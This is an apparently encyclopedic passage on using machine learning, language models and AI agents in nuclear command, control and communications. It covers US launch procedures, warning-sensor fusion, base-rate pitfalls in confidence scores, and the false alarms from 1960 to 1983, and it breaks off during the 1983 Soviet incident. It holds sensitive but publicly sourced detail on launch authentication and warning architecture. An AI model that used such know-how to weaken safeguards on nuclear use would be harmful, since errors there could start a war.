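# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

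## What a nuclear command system does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, help its leader decide how to respond, and carry the leader's order to the crews who would fire the weapons. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. Computers were in use by the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked the centres that directed anti-aircraft missiles and fighters over North America (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Governments now have to decide whether to use machine learning (programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer) and language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in any part of NC3. The risk depends on the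 step, because some mistakes would only waste time while others could start a war.

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through an established chain of command. NC3 is the apparatus that makes this possible: command posts, radars, satellites, cables, codes, checklists and trained staff. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls the first the "ways" and the second the "means" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Software that routes a message around a dead satellite link is part of the means, while software that recommends a strike also affects the exercise of authority.

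The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces (which includes telling them to stop) and managing them. Force management, the most routine of the five, covers assignment, training, supply and maintenance. It is also the function in which people have the most time to notice a software error.

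Nobody designed the US nuclear command system as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and Shanahan puts the Air Force's share alone at more than 100. They range from plain telephone lines to satellites built to work through the effects of a nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense distinguishes an everyday layer from the "thin line", the hardened links that must connect the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders through any attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that most of the systems also serve conventional forces. Because of this overlap, which specialists call entanglement, an attack on a conventional network, or a software change to it, may also affect the nuclear one.

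### Always and never

A nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the leader gives a valid order, even after a surprise attack, and never go off without one, whether through accident, theft or mutiny. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe these two requirements as a dilemma, because many measures that serve one endanger the other. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from headquarters stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if headquarters has been destroyed. From Eisenhower's time, American presidents guarded against that second problem by authorising some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons (predelegation). Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must hold everything a legitimate order needs, and so can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further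 down the chain of command. They add a third requirement, civilian control stricter than for any conventional weapon, which can make the first two even harder to reconcile.

Warning systems face a similar trade-off. If engineers set a detector to miss almost nothing, it will report attacks that are not happening (false positives). If they set it more strictly, it may miss a real attack.

The "always" half matters so much because nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an attacker that it cannot escape retaliation by first destroying the other side's weapons or the means of ordering their use. Strategists call retaliation after absorbing an attack a second strike. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argues that stable deterrence depends on a successful first strike being impossible.

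Arms controllers commonly use "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces quickly. Arceneaux uses the term more broadly, for the ability of states to get through a crisis without escalating to nuclear use, and argues that command arrangements directly affect it. If, early in a crisis, a state gives lower-level commanders the power to use nuclear weapons, Arceneaux argues, the crisis becomes more dangerous. AI outside the command system can also upset stability. Shanahan's example is software that reliably finds submarines and mobile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. A state that feared such tracking might feel pressure to fire early.

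### The American chain, from satellite to launch

The American system is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives an unusually full account of it, based on declassified papers and interviews. The interviewees included Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command in charge of the nuclear mission.

Planning starts years before any alarm. The US president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. This produces a set of strike options, which planners keep revising. For example, if Russia dismantles a missile silo, they remove it from the target list.

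The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would detect an attack first. They watch the whole Earth for the heat of large rocket engine plumes and immediately send their data to ground stations, which forward it to North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Some minutes later, radars at five sites in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom pick up the missiles in mid-flight, track them, and estimate where they came from and where they will land.

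A detection is still some way from a warning. The Department of Defense describes four steps:

1. Surveillance: sensors detect events and report them.
2. Correlation: staff and computers combine the reports with one another and with intelligence.
3. Warning: automated displays present the events, and people confirm them by voice with the sensor sites.
4. Assessment: NORAD's commander judges whether an attack on North America is in progress.

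Dual phenomenology means that two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, should agree. Accounts differ on how strictly this is required. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. Knight-Boyle writes that warning teams give a first estimate of their confidence shortly after satellites detect a launch, and that the president might hear of it, and might even decide, before radar data is available. The Department of Defense's own wording, that two sources "help clarify the operational situation", fits Knight-Boyle's account better. Agreement raises confidence, but that wording doesn't require it before the president is told.

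If the warning looks credible, officers convene an emergency conference over secure lines. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people join until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would join almost at once. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the options. The president alone can order nuclear use and doesn't need anyone's agreement, and some advisers may not be on the line. Blair (2018) reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that, with missiles in flight, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

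If the president wants to discuss a strike, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The options are in the "black book", which is kept in a briefcase (the "football") that a military aide carries near the president at all times. After Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense, staff cut them down to something that a later aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president may also wait, or ask for a strike that is not in the book. STRATCOM can draw up a new plan with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time for one with hundreds. Public accounts conflict even on whether the football also holds secure communications equipment. Knight-Boyle says that it does, but Blair says that it does not.

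When giving the order, presidents identify themselves to the officer receiving it with a code printed on a card, the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The command center then composes an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons and codes that authenticate the message. Crews compare the authentication codes with a set from a locked safe. According to Blair, the Pentagon's command center and its alternates hold every code in the message, so a match shows only that the order came from one of those posts. The crews have to assume that the president authorized it.

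How crews carry out a launch order depends on the weapon. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, each with five two-person crews. The crews enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough to launch, so three crews could refuse without stopping it. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Blair writes that if the order came with no earlier rise in alert, the submarine would surface to confirm it. Bombers would need about eight hours to get near the target country. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

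Aircraft back up the fixed command posts. The E-4B can take over from the Pentagon and the E-6B from STRATCOM, and an E-6B crew can relay orders to submarines or launch land-based missiles from the air. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times, while the Department of Defense says only that one is always ready to take off within minutes.

Machines already do much of this. Saltini and colleagues list software that characterises threats from raw sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, shows commanders their options and the likely consequences, and composes the launch message after a human decision. NORAD's commander, the officer who runs the conference, the president, and the crews who hold the keys all act between these programs.

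### Four kinds of automation

In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same month Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Much of the contradiction arises because they mean different software. Mishra and Reiner count old rule-based programs as AI, whereas Shanahan worries mostly about newer and more opaque models. Some disagreement remains, since Mishra and Reiner also describe machine learning that already processes the data reaching NORAD. The same confusion occurs on a larger scale in the public debate, so it helps to distinguish four things.

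**Fixed rules** do what a programmer wrote. One example is early-warning software that raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can read the rule and test it. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred such transparent programs. Fixed rules fail in situations the programmer did not foresee. Even simple rules can be dangerous, because they can fire missiles as well as raise alerts.

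**Statistical classifiers** learn from past examples to sort new cases or estimate a probability. Mishra and Reiner describe programs that use equipment records to predict which part will fail, so that technicians can schedule maintenance before it does. A wrong prediction wastes an inspection or, at worst, leaves a radar out of service. The same technique could label an infrared flash as a missile or as something else, but errors would be far more serious, and there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack to train on.

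**Language models** generate text based on patterns in the enormous quantities of text they were trained on. They would most likely be used around the emergency conference, to summarise intelligence reports for advisers. That would make them decision-support tools, which summarise, predict or recommend but leave the choice to a person. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a good deal since then, but he also worries that, however good the model, an analyst far outside the nuclear chain of command may use one to draft an assessment that is passed upward without the president ever learning that a machine helped produce it. He wants officials to disclose any such use.

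**Agents** pursue a goal by taking actions, such as querying databases, running other programs and sending messages, with little or no supervision. A command might put one in charge of rerouting traffic when an attack cuts communication links, a job that Saltini and colleagues think humans cannot do fast enough. Further down the chain, an agent with access to the codes could transmit a launch order. When an agent makes a mistake, it has already acted, whereas someone may still question a mistaken report from a classifier or language model. Shanahan expects it to be far harder to enforce limits on what agents do than to direct them toward a task. This is a problem because half the requirement for a nuclear command system is that weapons are never used by accident or without authorization.

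### Other states, and what stays secret

Russia's system resembles the American one in size and age, with hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues. China's is simpler and has less Cold War hardware, so new technology is easier to install. India and Pakistan use collective bodies under the prime minister. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a political council, which the prime minister chairs, and an executive council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority relies on its Strategic Plans Division for nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less backup infrastructure, so a single failure or strike could do disproportionate damage.

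Much of the detail is classified, in the United States and elsewhere. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, who set out to compare national systems, therefore call outside researchers' claims "necessarily modest". Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer what some American subsystems do and where AI might already be present. For information on the software, they relied largely on commanders' testimony, contractors' product pages and hints in policy documents.

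## Detecting a missile launch: from Cold War computers to machine learning

The first American computers built for nuclear warning tracked bombers. In the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), radar stations sent their data to large direction centres. Digital computers there assisted human operators, as Volmar (2019) explains in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*. The Air Force completed the basic network in December 1961, when missiles were already replacing bombers as the main threat. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that plans for running air defence if an attack destroyed SAGE became firm at about the same time.

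### BMEWS and the rising moon

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of giant radars at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts along an arc that depends only on its position, its velocity and gravity, so BMEWS needed only a few measurements early in the flight to estimate where the missile would land. According to Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners expected computers to predict the point of impact to within 300 miles, at least 15 minutes ahead.

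Each search radar had a fixed reflector larger than a football field and swept two thin fans of radio pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When an object crossed the fans, a computer estimated its path. A second, steerable radar could then follow the object, which improved the estimate and helped rule out false alarms. Screens at NORAD showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact and an alarm level. The whole process was normally automatic.

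Because money was short, Thule opened around the end of September 1960 with four search radars and no tracking radar. On 5 October the moon rose into the radars' fan-shaped beams, and its echoes set off alarm level five, the highest at the time. The lower beam detected the moon first and the upper beam 20 minutes later, a gap far too long for a missile. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impacts.

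Accounts of the mood that day conflict. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some versions describe calm officers and others describe panic, and repeats the popular detail that the warning was 99.9% certain. Ray doesn't mention that figure, and both he and Wainstein and colleagues say the warning was quickly dismissed. Because they were writing secret histories, they had less reason than a press officer to hide a panic.

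Wright's main point, that nobody had thought of the moon when designing the system, holds in either version. Engineers soon stopped lunar echoes from reaching the computer. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the reflectors then caused false reports. After that, satellites and their fragments set off both fans at Thule and Clear until a modification in July 1961. Each time, people found the cause and made a specific fix, which they could do because the system followed rules they could read.

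### What the machines decided

BMEWS covered only the northern approaches, and it gave leaders little information. Wainstein and colleagues write that in exercises, officials had to decide on retaliation knowing at best that a more or less large number of warheads was coming, approximately when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. In the late 1960s the United States added radio transmitters whose signals bounced between the ionosphere and the ground. Rising missiles disturbed these signals, and in 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles. Infrared satellites followed in the early 1970s. They were expected to extend the warning of an attack over the pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27, and they detected missiles by their heat, whereas the earlier systems used radio waves.

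In 1972 NORAD began to network these sensors through computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). The network later produced the false alarms named in that title. The alarms prompted US senators Hart and Goldwater to describe exactly who made which decisions in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

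The computers compared heat signatures with those of earlier Soviet missiles, calculated trajectories, counted missiles and sent the results to four command posts. Duty officers then conferred about anything ambiguous, and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless detections and sensor changes, and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Nobody had ever convened the final type of conference, which would bring in the president.

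Hart and Goldwater concluded that, at every step, only people could order action. At one important step this was only formally true, because the person giving the order followed a fixed rule. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack. After that month's false alarms, the officer's instructions in most conditions were to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data before alerting the crews.

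### From heat to a predicted impact

Detection still begins with an infrared satellite, which records heat as a bright spot. Software then checks whether the spot behaves like a rocket. A wildfire stays in place, and sunlight reflecting off a cloud can be as bright as an engine plume but does not climb and accelerate as a missile does. A rocket carrying a satellite does behave like a missile because the two are physically almost the same, so software has to distinguish them by launch site, direction and known schedules.

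Real missile events are hard to pick out among the false alarms. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that US Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or about five real events a month. John Stengel of the contractor Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that more sensitive satellites produce more false tracks.

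When the engines burn out, the plume disappears and ground radars take over tracking. The delay of an echo gives a missile's distance, the direction of the beam gives its bearing, and repeated measurements give its velocity. Radars must also tell warheads from decoys and spent rocket stages. The equipment is still being replaced. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) records the arrival of a new long-range radar at Clear, where the second BMEWS station once stood.

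Fusion software then matches the satellite and radar tracks that belong to the same object. An error here may make one missile appear as two, or two as one. The software uses the joined tracks to calculate launch points, impact points and the size of the attack. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system does this.

Detecting missiles is easier than characterising an attack. In the 1960s, officials hoped that infrared satellites would help them judge whether a few explosions were an accident or the start of a salvo, and whether an attacker was aiming at military forces or cities and had deliberately spared the government. Sensors can show how many missiles were launched, where they came from and their likely targets. Officials would still have to infer the attacker's purpose from this information, and their choice of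 response would depend most on that inference.

### Where machine learning is used, tested and proposed

Missile early warning relies on fixed rules. The machine learning program that Mishra and Reiner describe at NORAD, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data sat in separate systems. NORAD trusts software to combine its data, which requires less trust than letting software declare an attack.

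False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, a filter for infrared satellites, is the best-documented example of machine learning in missile warning. It examines dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and labels the track real or false. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the method could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by early 2025. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described its benefits as conditional on its success.

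The trial result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If real tracks were as rare as they are in daily work, the trial included only about 80, and a filter that kept all 80 could still lose nearly 4% of real tracks in the long run. For a warning system, losing a real track is also worse than keeping a false one, because operators can dismiss a false track but never see one that the filter has deleted. An 80% cut in clutter would not reduce the risk of a nuclear false alarm by 80%, because operators already dismiss almost all of those tracks, and the dangerous ones are those that look most like missiles to both programs and people.

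In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a more ambitious system that would merge satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of space and missile threats. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires the software to display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. The software should also attribute events to particular actors and attach a confidence score to each alert. Alerts could go to an analyst who must approve them, to a person who can intervene but doesn't have to approve them, or straight into automated processes. The request doesn't mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the system as an aid to missile defence.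 But missile defence and nuclear warning share many sensors, so software bought for missile defence could end up being used for nuclear warning too.

Other ideas have less support. Agahi mentions software that would compare a suspected launch with a library of known infrared signatures, which refines what the satellites already did in 1980. Agahi also mentions software that would recognise a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. This looks especially useful because many past alarms began with broken equipment. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the United States is already integrating advanced AI into nuclear command, but their evidence is indirect, such as the national laboratories' agreements with AI companies. New software is not in itself evidence of such integration. When Space Operations Command accepted new ground software for the warning satellites in September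 2025, it advertised speed, accuracy and protection against cyberattacks, and did not mention machine learning.

### What a model cannot learn from past launches

There is no data from a real nuclear missile attack, but a model can train on test launches, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars. This may train it very well to recognise a rocket, but not to interpret the data from a large attack, with hundreds of launches at once, communications failing and explosions blinding some of the sensors. Developers have to simulate those conditions, and DIU says it will favour companies that can generate synthetic data. However, a simulation includes only what its designers thought of. The designers of BMEWS set out to reject meteors and atmospheric effects, so they would presumably have simulated both, but they would presumably not have simulated the moon.

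New weapons can also invalidate the assumptions behind a warning system. The designers of BMEWS assumed that missiles would come over the pole on a predictable arc, but by the late 1960s the Soviet Union was testing an orbital weapon that could avoid its coverage. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists hypersonic glide vehicles among the current challenges. These steer within the atmosphere, so their early path does not determine where they will land. A program that extrapolates an arc will predict the wrong target. A classifier trained without examples of such vehicles may put one in the closest existing category or reject it as noise, perhaps with high confidence.

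That confidence score needs careful interpretation even for familiar missiles. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the tracks it scores at 90% turn out to be real. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of real and false examples, because otherwise a model can do well by labeling every track false. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on such a balanced set and gives a track a score of 99%. If false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1 in daily use, as Sodders reports, the chance that this track is real is only about 8%. Engineers can correct for this when they know the true proportion. They have records of launches to work from, but they would have to guess the proportion for nuclear attacks and would have no record of past attacks to check the corrected score against.

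Operators may also be unable to see why a model reached its answer. In 1960, NORAD's staff could reject the moon alarm because the system showed its results separately, so they could see that there was an alarm but no predicted impact. A single combined score of 97% would have hidden that gap. DIU asks for "transparent reasoning" and a record of where the data came from. The record is easy enough to provide, but it is much harder to establish whether a large neural network's explanation of its answer matches what it computed, and officers would have minutes at most to examine the explanation.

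### What two alarms are worth

The traditional protection against a mistaken sensor is dual phenomenology, which means that infrared and radar readings must agree. Hays writes that the term does not appear in unclassified US government documents, but Hart and Goldwater used it in 1980, when they described dual phenomenology as a critical and long-standing design feature.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any hour is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 hour in 100,000, or about once in 11 years. In a billion hours there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and give 10,000 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is therefore 99 in 10,099, or about 1%, even though the sensor is excellent.

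Now add a second sensor of the same quality. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Agreement between them then means an attack almost every time. But suppose that they also share some fault that makes both alarm falsely in 1 hour in a million:

| What has happened | True alarms in a billion hours | False alarms in a billion hours | Chance of an attack |
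|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarms | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 98 | 0.1 | about 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault agree | 98 | 1,000 | about 9% |

Although the shared fault is ten times rarer than a false alarm from either sensor, it removes nearly all the value of their agreement as evidence of an attack. For agreement to mean a 90% chance of attack, the fault would have to occur less often than about once in 90 million hours (more than 10,000 years). No test could demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers would have to argue from the design that the two channels share nothing that could fail.

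The result also depends on the assumed chance of an attack. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 10,000 per hour, a single alarm from the same sensor would mean about a 91% chance that the attack was real. Wright worries that officers would read ambiguous data differently at a time of tension, and to some extent they would be right to. But nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and a small change in an officer's guess can determine whether an alarm seems more likely to be an attack or a fault.

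If one model processes both infrared and radar data before anyone sees a result, the two channels share a possible source of error. A bad update, a corrupted training set or a pattern learned by mistake could produce a false satellite track and a matching false radar track. Operators would see two sensors in agreement, although neither had recorded such a track. A record of where the data came from would not reveal the error, since it would correctly list two separate sources.

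Fusion still has advantages. A model that combines data from both sensors may detect a faint launch that neither sensor would report alone, and a warning system would miss slightly more attacks if it required both sensors to agree, 2 in 100 in the example instead of 1. A command could use the fused model to direct operators' attention without counting its output as confirmation. Confirmation would come from two separate chains of software, each taking data directly from its own kind of sensor and displaying its own result. Two models from different suppliers would not be enough if both had been trained on the same simulated attacks, because they could miss the same kinds of attack.

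The American warning system already had part of this arrangement in 1980. The satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, which also received NORAD's processed version. When a failed chip caused NORAD to report missiles that did not exist that June, officers could see that the direct feeds showed no missiles.

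## Telling a real attack from a false alarm: 1979 to 1995

Four false alarms come up most often in arguments about computers and nuclear war. In November 1979, an exercise appeared on live American warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused another American false alarm. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missile launches, and in January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed a Russian radar crew. The usual lesson, that the machines were wrong and a human saved the world, fits 1983 fairly well. It fits the American cases less well, because a simple rule would have exposed the error about as quickly as the officers did, and people following procedures took some of the most worrying steps.

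### How often the alarm went off

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 conferences prompted by alarms in the 18 months to June 1980. Only four of these alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts the first steps to protect the forces. Faults in computers and communications equipment caused further false indications. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records.

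The November exercise and the chip caused two of the four serious alarms. In the other two, the sensors had detected something real. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended five minutes later, once officers knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

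The remaining alarm, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar on the West Coast picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while the radar predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

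The officer broke the rule and was right. NORAD's confidence may also have been justified, since the radar was tracking an object. But people can easily mistake high confidence that the equipment is working for high confidence that an attack is under way. Software that attaches a confidence score to each alert could cause the same confusion unless its designers make clear what the score refers to.

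### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning system, in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and that the radars showed nothing coming from the sea. In a real attack, both would have detected missiles. The threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

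By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defence secretary on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report that missile bases went on low-level alert, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret to someone who could check, and a full alert would have been hard to hide.

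The cause of the 1979 false alarm is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. It says NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and the simulated attack somehow moved from the test to the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure after four months of investigation. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

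NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. In September 1980 it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office for Congress. Before then, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how software at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and how an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position the next day. Neither error escalated. A general was monitoring each test, and before the second one everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice and joined an open voice line. They recognised the false attack immediately because they knew that a simulation was running.

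The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the chip produced numbers full of 2s. The story is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, an alarm nearly reached the president by telephone without anyone convening the conference designed to include him.

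### June 1980: a chip that wrote 2s

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each command post. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The longer alarm of 3 June can be pieced together from Hart and Goldwater, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and a NORAD chronology, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*:

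| Minutes from the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 some seconds later |
| Under 2 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| About 14 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a first conference |
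| About 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point the display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed correct throughout, so NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. It later added a display that showed the outgoing data.

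The alarm lasted half an hour, which is odd if the officers knew so soon that it was false. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other actions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of it, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The president's aircraft had taxied into position for take-off before an officer told its crew to stay there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

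On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred. A program installed to catch the error did not do so in time. Strategic Air Command sent crews to start their engines, as it had during an identical false alarm three days earlier. It stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD had immediately reported no confidence in the displays. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, probably by mistake. Hart and Goldwater do not list one, and Odom wrote in a memo that day, which the National Security Archive has published, that the alarm had stayed below that level.

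Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater's conclusion better fits what happened in June 1980. Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts* that bombers on the ground need a head start to escape an attack, so their crews had to react to any warning, however doubtful. Starting the engines was easy to reverse, and many more decisions would have been needed before a strike.

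The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, that the same alarms could have led to bombers taking off, or worse, if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the alarms. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as propaganda, but the concern was reasonable whatever the motive. When journalists later asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

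Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one.

### September 1983: five missiles that were not there

The evidence for the Soviet case is much thinner. It consists mainly of interviews and memoirs from after the Soviet Union's collapse, with nothing like the American memos to check them against.

Soviet warning satellites of the time followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This angle avoided most of the sunlight reflected from the ground. But shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a few days after the equinox, the sun and a satellite lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The computer reported one launch and then four more within minutes, and gave the warning its highest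 reliability rating.

Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Within minutes he reported that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was also an engineer who knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. The staff watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile. The ground radars had also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. By his own account, Petrov thought the odds that the warning was real were about even, and he relied partly on instinct.

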